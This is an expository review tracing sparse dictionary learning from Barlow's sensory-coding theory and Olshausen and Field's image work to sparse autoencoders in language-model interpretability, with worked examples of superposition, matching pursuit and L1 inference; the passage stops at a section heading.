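# The origins of sparse dictionary learning in neural network interpretability

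## What is a sparse dictionary, and why look for one inside a neural network?

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing data as combinations of a few recurring parts. Given a collection of vectors, such as small patches of photographs turned into lists of pixel values, these methods learn a large set of component vectors, called the dictionary, and express each data vector as a weighted sum of a handful of them. Vision scientists and signal processing engineers developed the idea in the 1990s. In the 2020s, researchers began using it to break down the numbers that a language model computes internally. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network by breaking it into components that are easier to understand than the whole.

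A network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron (or unit). Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, treats the list as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, all at right angles. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as three parts of one to two parts of another.

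A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but the term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would count "cat plus car" as a feature as readily as "cat". The second, a property that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might detect before any biologist does. They tentatively chose the third, a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

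They also adopted the hypothesis that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The main argument for this is that a layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's neurons and then applies a simple non-linear function, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if that feature is represented by a direction. The hypothesis requires only the step from features to activation to be linear, so a feature may still depend on the input in a very complicated way.

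### Local and distributed codes

A dictionary would be unnecessary if every feature had its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations* called this arrangement, with one unit for each entity, a local representation. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many entities.

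Thorpe (1989) illustrated the difference with coloured shapes, and Olah retells the example in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023). Suppose a group of neurons, each either on or off, has to represent four shapes in four colours, sixteen items in all.

| Code | Neurons needed | Neurons on for one item | What an observer learns from one active neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: one neuron per coloured shape | 16 | 1 | The exact item |
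| Semi-local: separate neurons for shapes and for colours | 8 | 2 | The colour or the shape |
| Dense: a different on/off pattern for each item | 4 | 0 to 4 | Only that the item is one of eight |

With the local code, someone who records a single neuron can fully describe it with a label such as "red circle", but they will not find a neuron for red. A linear probe (a weighted sum of neurons, fitted to predict some property) would still predict "red" perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red things. Olah warns against concluding from this that the code has a "red" feature.

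The semi-local code does have one, and its neurons are just as easy to read one at a time. But the code is ambiguous when objects appear together. A red circle and a blue square turn on the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so do a blue circle and a red square. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem, and it also restricts what later layers can compute. Suppose a neuron in the next layer should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. Its weights for black and circle must together exceed its threshold, and so must its weights for white and triangle, so the four weights add up to more than twice the threshold. Black triangles and white circles use the same four weights, so at least one of them will also exceed the threshold. The same neuron is easy to build on top of a local code.

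Four on/off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, exactly one for each item in the dense code. Each neuron is on for eight items, which have nothing in common unless someone assigned the patterns carefully. An observer who saw a neuron fire for a green square, a red circle and six other items could not give it a sensible name. For most colours and shapes, no weighted sum of the four neurons could pick them out either.

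Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, quotes a later statement by Thorpe that nobody can interpret one unit of a distributed code without knowing the state of the others. Roy points out, however, that in a classic model of reading, a unit for one letter responds to many different words and still has a clear meaning by itself. A unit that responds to many items can therefore be interpreted by itself (the neuron for red responds to four), as long as those items share a property.

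Thorpe described a fourth code, "semi-distributed", in which the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. In Olah's reading, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Any single neuron is misleading because it fires for several colours or several shapes, but the directions "A plus B" and "D plus E" each stand for just one colour or shape. Many interpretability researchers suspect that language models represent information in roughly this way, which is why they look for directions instead of cataloguing neurons.

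Hinton and colleagues had already worked out how much such sharing can improve accuracy. If *n* units encode the position of a point in *k*-dimensional space, and each unit is on when the point falls within a distance *r* of its centre, the accuracy of the code is proportional to *n* · *r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less specific. The gain disappears if many points are present at once, because several then fall within the same unit's radius and the pattern of active units no longer distinguishes them. Coarse units therefore work only when the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

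Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, places sparse codes between local and dense codes. With *N* on/off neurons, a local code can distinguish *N* items, like the keys of a keyboard. A dense code can distinguish 2^*N* items, like the binary codes computers use for characters, but it can represent only one at a time. If each item turns on exactly three of a hundred neurons, a sparse code has 161,700 possible patterns, compared with a hundred for a local code, and can still represent a few items at once.

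### The model

A sparse dictionary puts this into one equation:

x ≈ Da

Here x is a data vector with *d* entries. The dictionary D is a matrix with *m* columns, called atoms, each a vector with *d* entries. The code a is a list of *m* coefficients, nearly all zero, that give the amount of each atom in x. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the task in the same form, which is to find, from the data alone, a dictionary and codes that approximate the data well with few non-zero coefficients. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also approximate a network's activation as Da, plus a constant vector.

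In most uses *m* is larger than *d*, which makes the dictionary overcomplete, so the equation alone does not determine the code. For example, a dictionary in two dimensions might contain the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two atoms reproduce the data vector (1.2, 1.6) with coefficients 1.2 and 1.6. The third reproduces it alone with coefficient 2, and infinitely many other codes combine all three. Requiring the sparsest code selects the one that uses only the third atom. Finding the sparsest code is hard in general, and whether only one dictionary fits the data is a separate mathematical question.

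Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard tool for finding directions in data, cannot return those three atoms together. Its components lie at right angles, so there are at most as many of them as dimensions, and a typical data vector uses all of them. PCA can also miss obvious features. If all sixteen items in the semi-local code are equally common, the data from its eight neurons vary equally in every direction of a six-dimensional space, so PCA does not favour the direction for red over any other.

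Clustering goes to the opposite extreme and describes each item by one representative vector. Every code then has a single non-zero entry, and the coloured shapes need sixteen atoms. A dictionary can describe them with eight atoms, using two per item. But if it has room for sixteen, it can give each coloured shape its own atom, which makes the code sparser, with one non-zero entry instead of two. A preference for sparsity can therefore favour "red circle" over "red" and "circle". This is a practical concern for sparse autoencoders, the small networks that now learn most such dictionaries by reproducing their input through a sparse code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) lists projects that examined whether these networks end up with composed features of this kind.

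### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and disentanglement

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". Bricken and colleagues give two examples of polysemantic neurons. One, in the image classifier Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The other, in their own small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

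In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. At most *n* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions are not all perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, and argue that interference stays low if each feature is rarely active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes superposition as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

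Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but they could have other causes. Features may lie along directions that don't align with the neuron axes, as expected in a layer whose design gives those axes no special role. Bricken and colleagues found a less obvious cause by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint eliminates superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. A simple example has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. The prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so minimizing the loss favors a polysemantic neuron.

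A disentangled representation gives each factor of variation its own coordinate or group of coordinates. A factor of variation is a property of the data that can change independently of the others. The semi-local code is disentangled because it represents colour in one group of neurons and shape in another. A sparse code need not be disentangled. Földiák imagines a code that assigns each item a random subset of the neurons. Such a code can be as sparse as one whose neurons represent meaningful properties, but an observer could learn from it only whether a given item is present, not what the item resembles.

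The case for looking for sparse components thus depends on the empirical claim that each input has few causes. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, suggest that an image of millions of pixels has relatively few causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions, and that this could be why searching for sparse components tends to find causes. They present sparsity as a heuristic, not as the goal. For a language model, the corresponding claim is that few of the features it can represent are relevant to any one piece of text. This is plausible and consistent with the features found so far, but it remains an assumption of the method.

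### From neurons as the code to neurons as the data

In the vision science of the 1990s, x was a patch of an image, the atoms were patterns of light and dark, and each coefficient in the code a stood for the activity of one neuron in the visual cortex. Interpretability reverses these roles, an irony that a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* remarks on. The activity of the neurons is now the data x, and researchers look for sparse components behind it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) even calls the older finding superposition "under a different name", which fits the mathematics but leaves out the change of roles.

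Földiák points out that the primary visual cortex has about a hundred times as many neurons as there are optic nerve fibres indirectly supplying it, so the brain itself provides the larger set of units. If the superposition hypothesis holds for a language model, its layers represent more features than they have neurons, and the researcher has to build the larger set outside the model. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms, though they analysed one of 4,096 most closely.

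Evidence is also harder to find than in vision science, where researchers could compare their learned components with cells that physiologists had recorded. Nobody has an independent list of the features in a language model, so Bricken and colleagues proposed other tests: people should be able to state when each feature is active, its effects on later layers should agree with that statement, and the features together should account for a significant part of what the layer does. They did not take a position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The model's linear form is also open to doubt. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* acknowledges recent work in which some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, although it holds that sparse coding can still help to find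 them.

The attempt is still attractive because the number of possible states of a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and no one can inspect them all. People could work through a list of features, though, if each were understandable on its own. According to Bau, Elhage and colleagues are interested for safety reasons. They would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive, and they regard the ability to enumerate all its features as a promising tool for that.

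### A short chronology

In related work alongside sparse coding, researchers developed generative models with disentangled latents (hidden variables) and searched for single neurons that stand for concepts. The following history covers sparse coding and the work on neural codes that contributed to it.

- 1961: Barlow proposes that the brain represents information with sparse, interpretable signals.
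- 1986–1989: Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart set out the case for distributed representations, and Thorpe publishes his coloured shapes.
- 1993: Mallat and Zhang, in signal processing, express signals as sums of a few elements from a given overcomplete dictionary.
- 1996–1997: Olshausen and Field learn the dictionary from natural images and obtain atoms that resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex.
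- 2006: Aharon and colleagues publish K-SVD, an algorithm for learning overcomplete dictionaries, and Donoho publishes theory on when sparse signals can be recovered from few measurements.
- 2013: Mikolov and colleagues report that word vectors contain directions for properties such as gender.
- 2021: Olshausen returns, with LeCun among his co-authors, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, a paper in the bibliography of *Complete or Sparse* (2026).
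- 2022: Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in toy models.
- 2023: Bricken and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations, as do Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, whose manuscript also dates from 2023.
- 2024–2025: Variants multiply, and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) records applications as far afield as protein structure and medical imaging.

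## Where did sparse coding come from, and what did it find in images?

Sparse coding grew out of a theory about how the nervous system processes messages from the sense organs. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, considered what the relays between the sense organs and the brain might be for. A relay might pick out a few signals that matter to the animal, as some cells in a frog's retina seem to respond to possible prey. It might be a filter that other parts of the nervous system can adjust. Barlow spent most of the paper on a third possibility, that relays recode messages to make them less redundant.

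In information theory, redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. A code can reduce redundancy without losing information by giving each input its own output. Barlow assumed that a nerve fibre either carries an impulse in a short time interval or does not, and that a relay can reduce only the average number of impulses. Under these assumptions, the best code uses outputs with few impulses for common inputs and outputs with many impulses for rare ones.

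Suppose two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others, X and Y, leave it. A and B both fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. An economical code uses no impulses for silence, the most common input, and fires both X and Y for "B without A", the rarest. It uses one impulse each for "A alone" and "A with B". If X is the fibre that fires for "A alone", then X is active exactly when A and B differ. X's response depends on A and B together, so even this small code has a unit that represents a relation between inputs.

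Barlow also speculated, "for entertainment only", that very few neurons, perhaps a single one, might represent everything an animal senses at a given moment. He compared this to how a writer can evoke a complex scene with four words a second from a vocabulary of about ten thousand. If a million cells together produced one impulse every tenth of a second, each would fire about once a day.

Barlow turned this speculation into a doctrine in his 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the paper's five "dogmas". According to one, the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Another is that perception corresponds to the activity of a few neurons selected from a very large number of high-level ones, each representing a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolizes. Gross (2002),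 in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, explains that Barlow did not mean one neuron per object, because he thought a single cell could not represent the many aspects of a percept. Since there are more cardinals than popes, Barlow called his neurons "cardinal" cells, in contrast to William James's single "pontifical" cell.

Barlow later gave up the argument from economy. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he pointed out that the primary visual cortex has many more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. Unless most of those neurons hardly ever fire, the cortex's capacity far exceeds the information it receives, and redundancy must increase. He saw no convincing evidence that they fire so rarely.

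Barlow still preferred codes with little overlap, but for a different reason. To learn, an animal has to estimate how often things happen. In a dense code, the counts of different events interfere with each other because the events share neurons. In a simple model, counting *R* different events reliably took about *R* neurons, while a dense code needs only log₂ *R* to tell them apart. Barlow concluded that coding should make hidden regularities explicit instead of removing them, which is closer than his original theory to what a dictionary does for an interpretability researcher.

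### A network that learns a sparse code

The 1961 theory set a goal but gave no procedure for reaching it. With *n* inputs of *m* levels each, there are (*mⁿ*)! reversible codes, far too many to search. Földiák's *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning* (1990) offered a procedure in which each neuron uses only information available at its own connections.

His network has three learning rules. When an output neuron is active, its connections move towards the current input, so it becomes more responsive to similar inputs (a form of Hebbian learning). If two output neurons fire together more often than independent neurons would, they inhibit each other more strongly (the anti-Hebbian rule). Each neuron also raises its threshold if it fires above a target rate and lowers it if it fires below that rate.

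Akira Date's lecture note *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2005) describes a test of a network with a grid of 8 by 8 pixels as input and 16 output neurons. Each image contained a random selection of the grid's 16 horizontal and vertical lines. The network was trained without labels, and most images contained several lines, yet each output neuron came to respond to one line, whereas clustering would have had to store whole images.

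*Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network with Hebbian excitatory and anti-Hebbian inhibitory neurons* (2018) reports that adjusting the amount of competition in a related network makes the learned features look more like "parts" or more like "wholes". The previous section's choice between "red" and "red circle" is a similar choice between parts and wholes.

### Why correlations miss edges

Photographs are harder than lines on a grid because nobody knows their components in advance, but researchers had a physiological target in the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, or V1. Each simple cell responds to a pattern of light and dark in a particular part of the view, called the cell's receptive field. These fields are localized (confined to a small region), oriented (elongated in one direction) and bandpass (sensitive to a limited range of coarse or fine detail).

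Field had been measuring the statistics of natural images since the 1980s. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) used his results to explain why earlier methods had not produced such fields. Correlations between pairs of pixels determine only how much an image varies at each spatial frequency, from coarse to fine. An edge also depends on phase, because waves of many frequencies have to line up in the same place. Field found that the curved, irregular edges of natural scenes keep this alignment only over a limited range of frequencies. Filters one to two octaves wide capture it best, which is about the bandwidth of simple cells.

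Olshausen and Field showed what pairwise statistics leave out by synthesizing new images from the statistics of an image of squiggly lines. Matching the statistics of every pair of pixels within an eight-pixel radius produced an image without the lines' local structure, but matching the joint statistics of blocks of only 3 by 3 pixels restored it.

PCA uses only pairwise correlations. Its components for 8 by 8 patches of natural scenes spread over the whole patch, and most are unlike any known cortical receptive field. The components look the same if the input is noise with the same spatial frequencies as natural images but random phases, so they contain no information about edges.

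### Olshausen and Field's algorithm

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field replaced correlation with sparsity as the objective. In the notation of the previous section, x is an image patch, D the dictionary and a the code, and the algorithm minimizes

E = ‖x − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second sums a penalty S over the coefficients, where λ sets the penalty's weight and σ is a scaling constant. They tried three choices of S, −exp(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x|, and got similar results with each. The last is the L1 penalty that many sparse autoencoders use.

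All three give a lower penalty to concentrated codes. For example, the codes (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) have the same sum of squares, but under log(1 + x²), with σ equal to 1, the first has a penalty of about 1.6 and the second about 2.2.

Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed and the algorithm finds the code for one patch by letting each coefficient change at a rate proportional to

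bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until the code settles. Here bᵢ measures how well atom *i* matches the patch, Cᵢⱼ measures how much atoms *i* and *j* overlap, and the last term, in which S′ is the slope of the cost, pushes the coefficient towards zero. Overlapping atoms therefore compete.

In the earlier example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) match the data vector (1.2, 1.6) with strengths 1.2, 1.6 and 2. If the third coefficient reaches 2, it inhibits the first by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the second by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, exactly cancelling their input. (In practice, the sparsity term would keep the third slightly below 2.) A single pass that only measured how well each atom matched would have left all three active.

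In the second step, the codes stay fixed and each atom moves in the direction of

⟨(x − Da) aᵢ⟩

which is the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed, multiplied by the atom's coefficient and averaged over many patches. Active atoms thus absorb more of the error. The algorithm also adjusts the length of each atom so that all coefficients keep the same variance. Otherwise it could reduce the sparsity cost simply by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients.

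Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping patches of stripes. It recovered the components each time from a random start. These tests matter because the true components of natural images are unknown, so the algorithm's results on photographs can't be checked in the same way.

The system then trained on ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Squared error gives most weight to coarse variation, so a filter first evened out the spatial frequencies. The filter also removed the finest detail. The system learned 192 atoms for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, updating them after every 100 patches, and settled after about 400,000 patches. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* reports a similar result with 144 atoms for 12 by 12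 patches.

Almost all the atoms became small, oriented patterns of light and dark, at different positions, angles and scales. The exceptions were some low-frequency atoms, which covered more of the patch. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Training increased the coefficients' kurtosis (a measure of how strongly values cluster near zero with occasional extremes) from 7 to 20.

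The starting kurtosis of 7 came from random atoms. It was positive because the sparsity term pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the dictionary is. A sparse code is therefore not proof that a dictionary has found structure, and the increase in kurtosis over a random dictionary is more informative.

Neither of these dictionaries had more atoms than pixels. Olshausen and Field studied dictionaries that do, called overcomplete, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). With such a dictionary, inference activates only the atoms needed to represent the image, so a unit's response depends on which other atoms fit the image. Olshausen and Field proposed this as an explanation for why simple cells respond in a mildly nonlinear way.

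### The comparison with visual cortex

An atom is the pattern a unit adds to the reconstruction, which may differ from the pattern that makes the unit respond. Physiologists measure what makes a cell respond, so Olshausen and Field mapped each model unit the same way, by presenting single spots at every position. The resulting receptive fields resembled the atoms but were somewhat smaller, because competition between units makes them more selective. Sparse autoencoders also separate response from contribution, since the encoder weights determine when a latent is active and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the reconstruction.

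| Property | Learned filters, average | Simple cells, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 1.1 octaves | 1.5 octaves |
| Length divided by width | 1.3 | 2 |

Olshausen and Field called these values "reasonably similar". However, the learned filters are noticeably stubbier, and averages give little information about whether the model has the right mixture of shapes. Rehn and Sommer later limited the number of active units instead of their total activity. They obtained a broader variety of fields, including unoriented ones, that fitted recordings from V1 more closely. The localized, oriented form is thus a robust result, but the details depend on the sparsity term.

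Olshausen and Field showed that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to produce receptive fields like those of simple cells. Other objectives might produce them too, and Olshausen and Field expected that statistical independence would. Sejnowski (2021) therefore overstated the evidence when he wrote, in his obituary *Horace Barlow*, that sparse coding and a related method of his own had shown Barlow was right that simple cells form a sparse and efficient code for natural scenes.

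Recordings are needed to test whether cortical neurons actually fire sparsely. In *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009) flashed natural scenes to anaesthetized ferrets and found that response behaviour varied widely. Barlow had already noted that estimates of cortical firing rates rose when physiologists began recording from animals without anaesthesia.

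The model also left much of V1 unexplained, including cells that respond to only one direction of movement, and it did not explain the highly non-linear cells at later stages of the visual pathway. Olshausen and Field suggested that the statistical dependencies remaining among the coefficients might explain these cells.

### Independent components and non-negative parts

Sejnowski's own method was independent component analysis (ICA). It also describes x as a weighted sum of learned components, but it assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, and that at most one of them follows a bell curve. Standard ICA has as many components as x has dimensions and reconstructs x exactly. Each coefficient is then a fixed weighted sum of pixels and can be computed without the others, unlike in sparse coding.

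Bell and Sejnowski's 1997 paper *The 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters* applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural scenes. The algorithm passes each output through a squashing function and adjusts the weights to make the joint outputs as varied as possible, which discourages outputs from repeating each other's information. The resulting filters were localized and oriented, much like Olshausen and Field's.

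Sparse coding's assumptions make this agreement less surprising. Olshausen and Field explain that their sparsity cost amounts to a prior assumption about how the coefficients are distributed. For example, the cost log(1 + x²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Adding up a separate cost for each coefficient amounts to assuming that the coefficients are independent. If reconstruction is exact and the dictionary is no larger than the data's dimension, sparse coding and ICA are nearly the same method. ICA also has uniqueness results that are relevant to the search for factors of variation, which a later section covers.

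Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) instead assumes that no entry of the data, the components or the code is negative, so components can only add to each other. Lee and Seung's 1999 paper *Learning the Parts of Objects by Non-negative Matrix Factorization* applied it to 2,429 small images of faces, with 49 components. Many of the components looked like parts of a face, such as a mouth, a nose or an eye. On the same images, PCA's components looked like ghostly whole faces. PCA both adds and subtracts these, so much of their detail cancels out. A form of clustering gave typical whole faces.

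These results were easy to interpret because each face was a sum of parts, such as a nose and a mouth, rather than one face minus half of another. But non-negativity doesn't guarantee parts. Hoyer's 2004 paper *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* applied NMF to a less carefully aligned set of faces and obtained components that covered the whole face. Adding an explicit sparsity constraint made the components local. Lee and Seung's parts therefore came partly from using photographs in which every nose was in about the same place.

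### Did stacked sparse layers find concepts?

Edges and noses are much simpler than the things Barlow's neurons stand for, which are as complex as words. The natural next step was to learn a sparse code of the sparse code. This became practical after 2006, when Hinton, Osindero and Teh showed how to train a deep network without labels, one layer at a time, with each layer learning from the output of the layer below.

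Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained a two-layer sparse network on natural image patches in *Sparse Deep Belief Net Model for Visual Area V2* (2007). Each layer was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns which patterns of hidden units make its input probable. They added a penalty that kept each hidden unit's average activity near a low target, much as Földiák's thresholds had. The first layer learned oriented edges. Units in the second layer combined several edges into more complex geometric features, including longer contours, corners and junctions. Their responses to angles resembled published recordings from V2, the area of the visual cortex that follows V1.

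*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, by Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), was far more ambitious. They trained a nine-layer network with about a billion connections on ten million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, using a thousand machines for three days. The objective again combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, here on the pooled activity of small groups of units.

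They looked for a face unit by testing every unit as a face detector on 37,000 labelled images, about 35% of which showed faces. For each unit, they tried twenty thresholds and kept the most accurate one.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit of the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best single linear filter | 74.0% |
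| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

The famous cat unit came from the same kind of search. Its accuracy was about 75%, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat". A unit for human bodies reached about 77%.

These effects are real. The network with random weights gained only two points from the same selection, and when the team removed images with faces from the training set, the best face unit fell to 72.5%. But the units are much less selective than the phrase "cat neuron" suggests. Even the face unit misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 images. The team also used labels to decide which units to look at, and used the same images to choose the unit, set its threshold and measure its accuracy. Finding the best face detector among many units does not show that the typical unit represents anything nameable, and the paper did not test that.

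Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) introduced a simpler way to obtain sparsity. Their autoencoder computes all its hidden values, sets all but the *k* largest to zero, and reconstructs the input from those *k* values. It needs no sparsity penalty to balance against the reconstruction error and no slow inference step. On images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 hidden units, the units learned small local strokes when *k* was 70 and something close to whole digits when *k* was 10. Very small values of *k* also left many units that never became active, which Makhzani and Frey avoided by starting with a large *k* and lowering it during training. They judged the units by eye and by how well a classifier could use them, but did not test whether each one matched a concept.

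### Why supervised training took over

Most of this work measured success by classification accuracy, and by that measure sparsity had already begun to look unnecessary. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Coates, Ng and Lee compared several ways of learning features for small colour photographs. Simple clustering, with enough clusters and well-chosen preprocessing, outperformed both sparse autoencoders and sparse restricted Boltzmann machines.

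Researchers had favoured learning without labels because labels were scarce and deep networks were hard to train from a random start. Both obstacles shrank quickly as ImageNet supplied more than a million labelled photographs, graphics processors made large networks practical to train, and simpler activation functions let the training signal reach the early layers. Even in the experiments of Le and colleagues, most of the improvement over the previous best system did not depend on unsupervised learning. Their network, trained with labels to sort ImageNet pictures into about 22,000 categories, reached 15.8% accuracy with an unsupervised stage and 13.6% without it, compared with 9.3% for the previous best system.

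Later in 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network trained only on labelled images in the annual ImageNet competition. The correct answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they wrote that they expected unsupervised pre-training to help but had left it out to keep the experiments simple. The network's first layer learned oriented edge filters and patches of colour without any sparsity penalty on its activity.

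## How is a dictionary learned, and when is it the right one?

Olshausen and Field's algorithm alternated between finding codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for fixed codes. Signal processing engineers often needed only the first step because they chose their own dictionary, such as a large collection of waves of different frequencies and durations. They developed faster methods for both steps and proved theorems about when there is only one right answer.

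Three atoms in a plane are enough to show most of the difficulties:

u₁ = (1, 0),  u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each atom has length one (0.87 stands for √3/2), and the three point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. They add up to zero, so adding the same constant to all three coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and every vector in the plane has infinitely many codes. Suppose one data vector is twice the second atom and another is the sum of the first two atoms.

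| Data vector | Code | Non-zero entries | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2u₂ | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 2u₂ | (−1, 1, −1) | 3 | 3 |
| 2u₂ | (−2, 0, −2) | 2 | 4 |
| u₁ + u₂ | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| u₁ + u₂ | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| u₁ + u₂ | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 5 |

For 2u₂, the true code is the only one with a single non-zero entry. But u₁ + u₂ equals −u₃, so its sparsest code uses only u₃, an atom that wasn't used to produce it. Requiring the coefficients to be non-negative solves this problem. Adding a negative constant to every entry of (1, 1, 0) would make the third entry negative, and adding a positive constant would make all three entries non-zero, so (1, 1, 0) becomes the sparsest code.

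### Finding the code for a known dictionary

An exhaustive search would try every possible set of active atoms. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) train autoencoders with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and let 40 be active at a time, which gives about 10⁹⁶ possible sets. The general problem is NP-hard, so practical methods use shortcuts.

Mallat and Zhang's matching pursuit chooses one atom at a time. It tracks the residual, the part of the data vector that the chosen atoms don't yet account for, which starts as the whole vector. At each step it takes the inner product of every atom with the residual, picks the atom whose product is largest in absolute value, adds that product to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the product times the atom from the residual.

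For 2u₂, the three inner products are −1, 2 and −1, so the algorithm gives u₂ a coefficient of 2, which leaves no residual. For u₁ + u₂, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it picks u₃ with coefficient −1 and stops at the wrong code.

If matching pursuit considers only positive inner products, u₁ and u₂ tie. Suppose it picks u₁ first, with coefficient 0.5. It then gives u₂ a coefficient of 0.75, returns to u₁ and raises its coefficient to 0.875, and so on, halving the remaining error each time. The first coefficient was too small because u₂ points partly away from u₁ and cancels some of its contribution. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this slow convergence by recalculating the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares after each choice, which gives (1, 1, 0) after two choices. Neither version removes an atom that it chose by mistake.

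L1 minimization adjusts all the coefficients together. It minimizes

½‖x − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

Replacing the number of non-zero entries by the sum of their absolute values makes the problem convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Iterative soft-thresholding (ISTA) repeats the update

a ← soft(a + ηDᵀ(x − Da), ηλ)

The first argument is the result of a step of size η that reduces the reconstruction error. The function soft then moves each coefficient towards zero by ηλ, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than ηλ.

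For the three atoms, a suitable step size is 2/3, which gives a threshold of 0.2 when λ = 0.3. If the coefficients for 2u₂ start at zero, the first update changes them to (−0.47, 1.13, −0.47). The first and third coefficients reach exactly zero at the eighth update, and the second approaches 1.7.

The true value is 2, so the penalty has shrunk the coefficient by 0.3. Shrinkage is worse when atoms partly cancel. For u₁ + u₂ with non-negative coefficients, the same λ gives (0.4, 0.4, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) points out that autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty have the same problem. One way to avoid it is to keep only the *k* largest values, as Makhzani and Frey did.

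L1 minimization can also select a wrong code that is no sparser than the true one. The vector 3u₁ + u₂ has three codes with two non-zero entries: (3, 1, 0), (2, 0, −1) and (0, −2, −3). The absolute values of their entries add up to 4, 3 and 5, so the method selects the second code when negative coefficients are allowed.

### When is there only one sparsest code?

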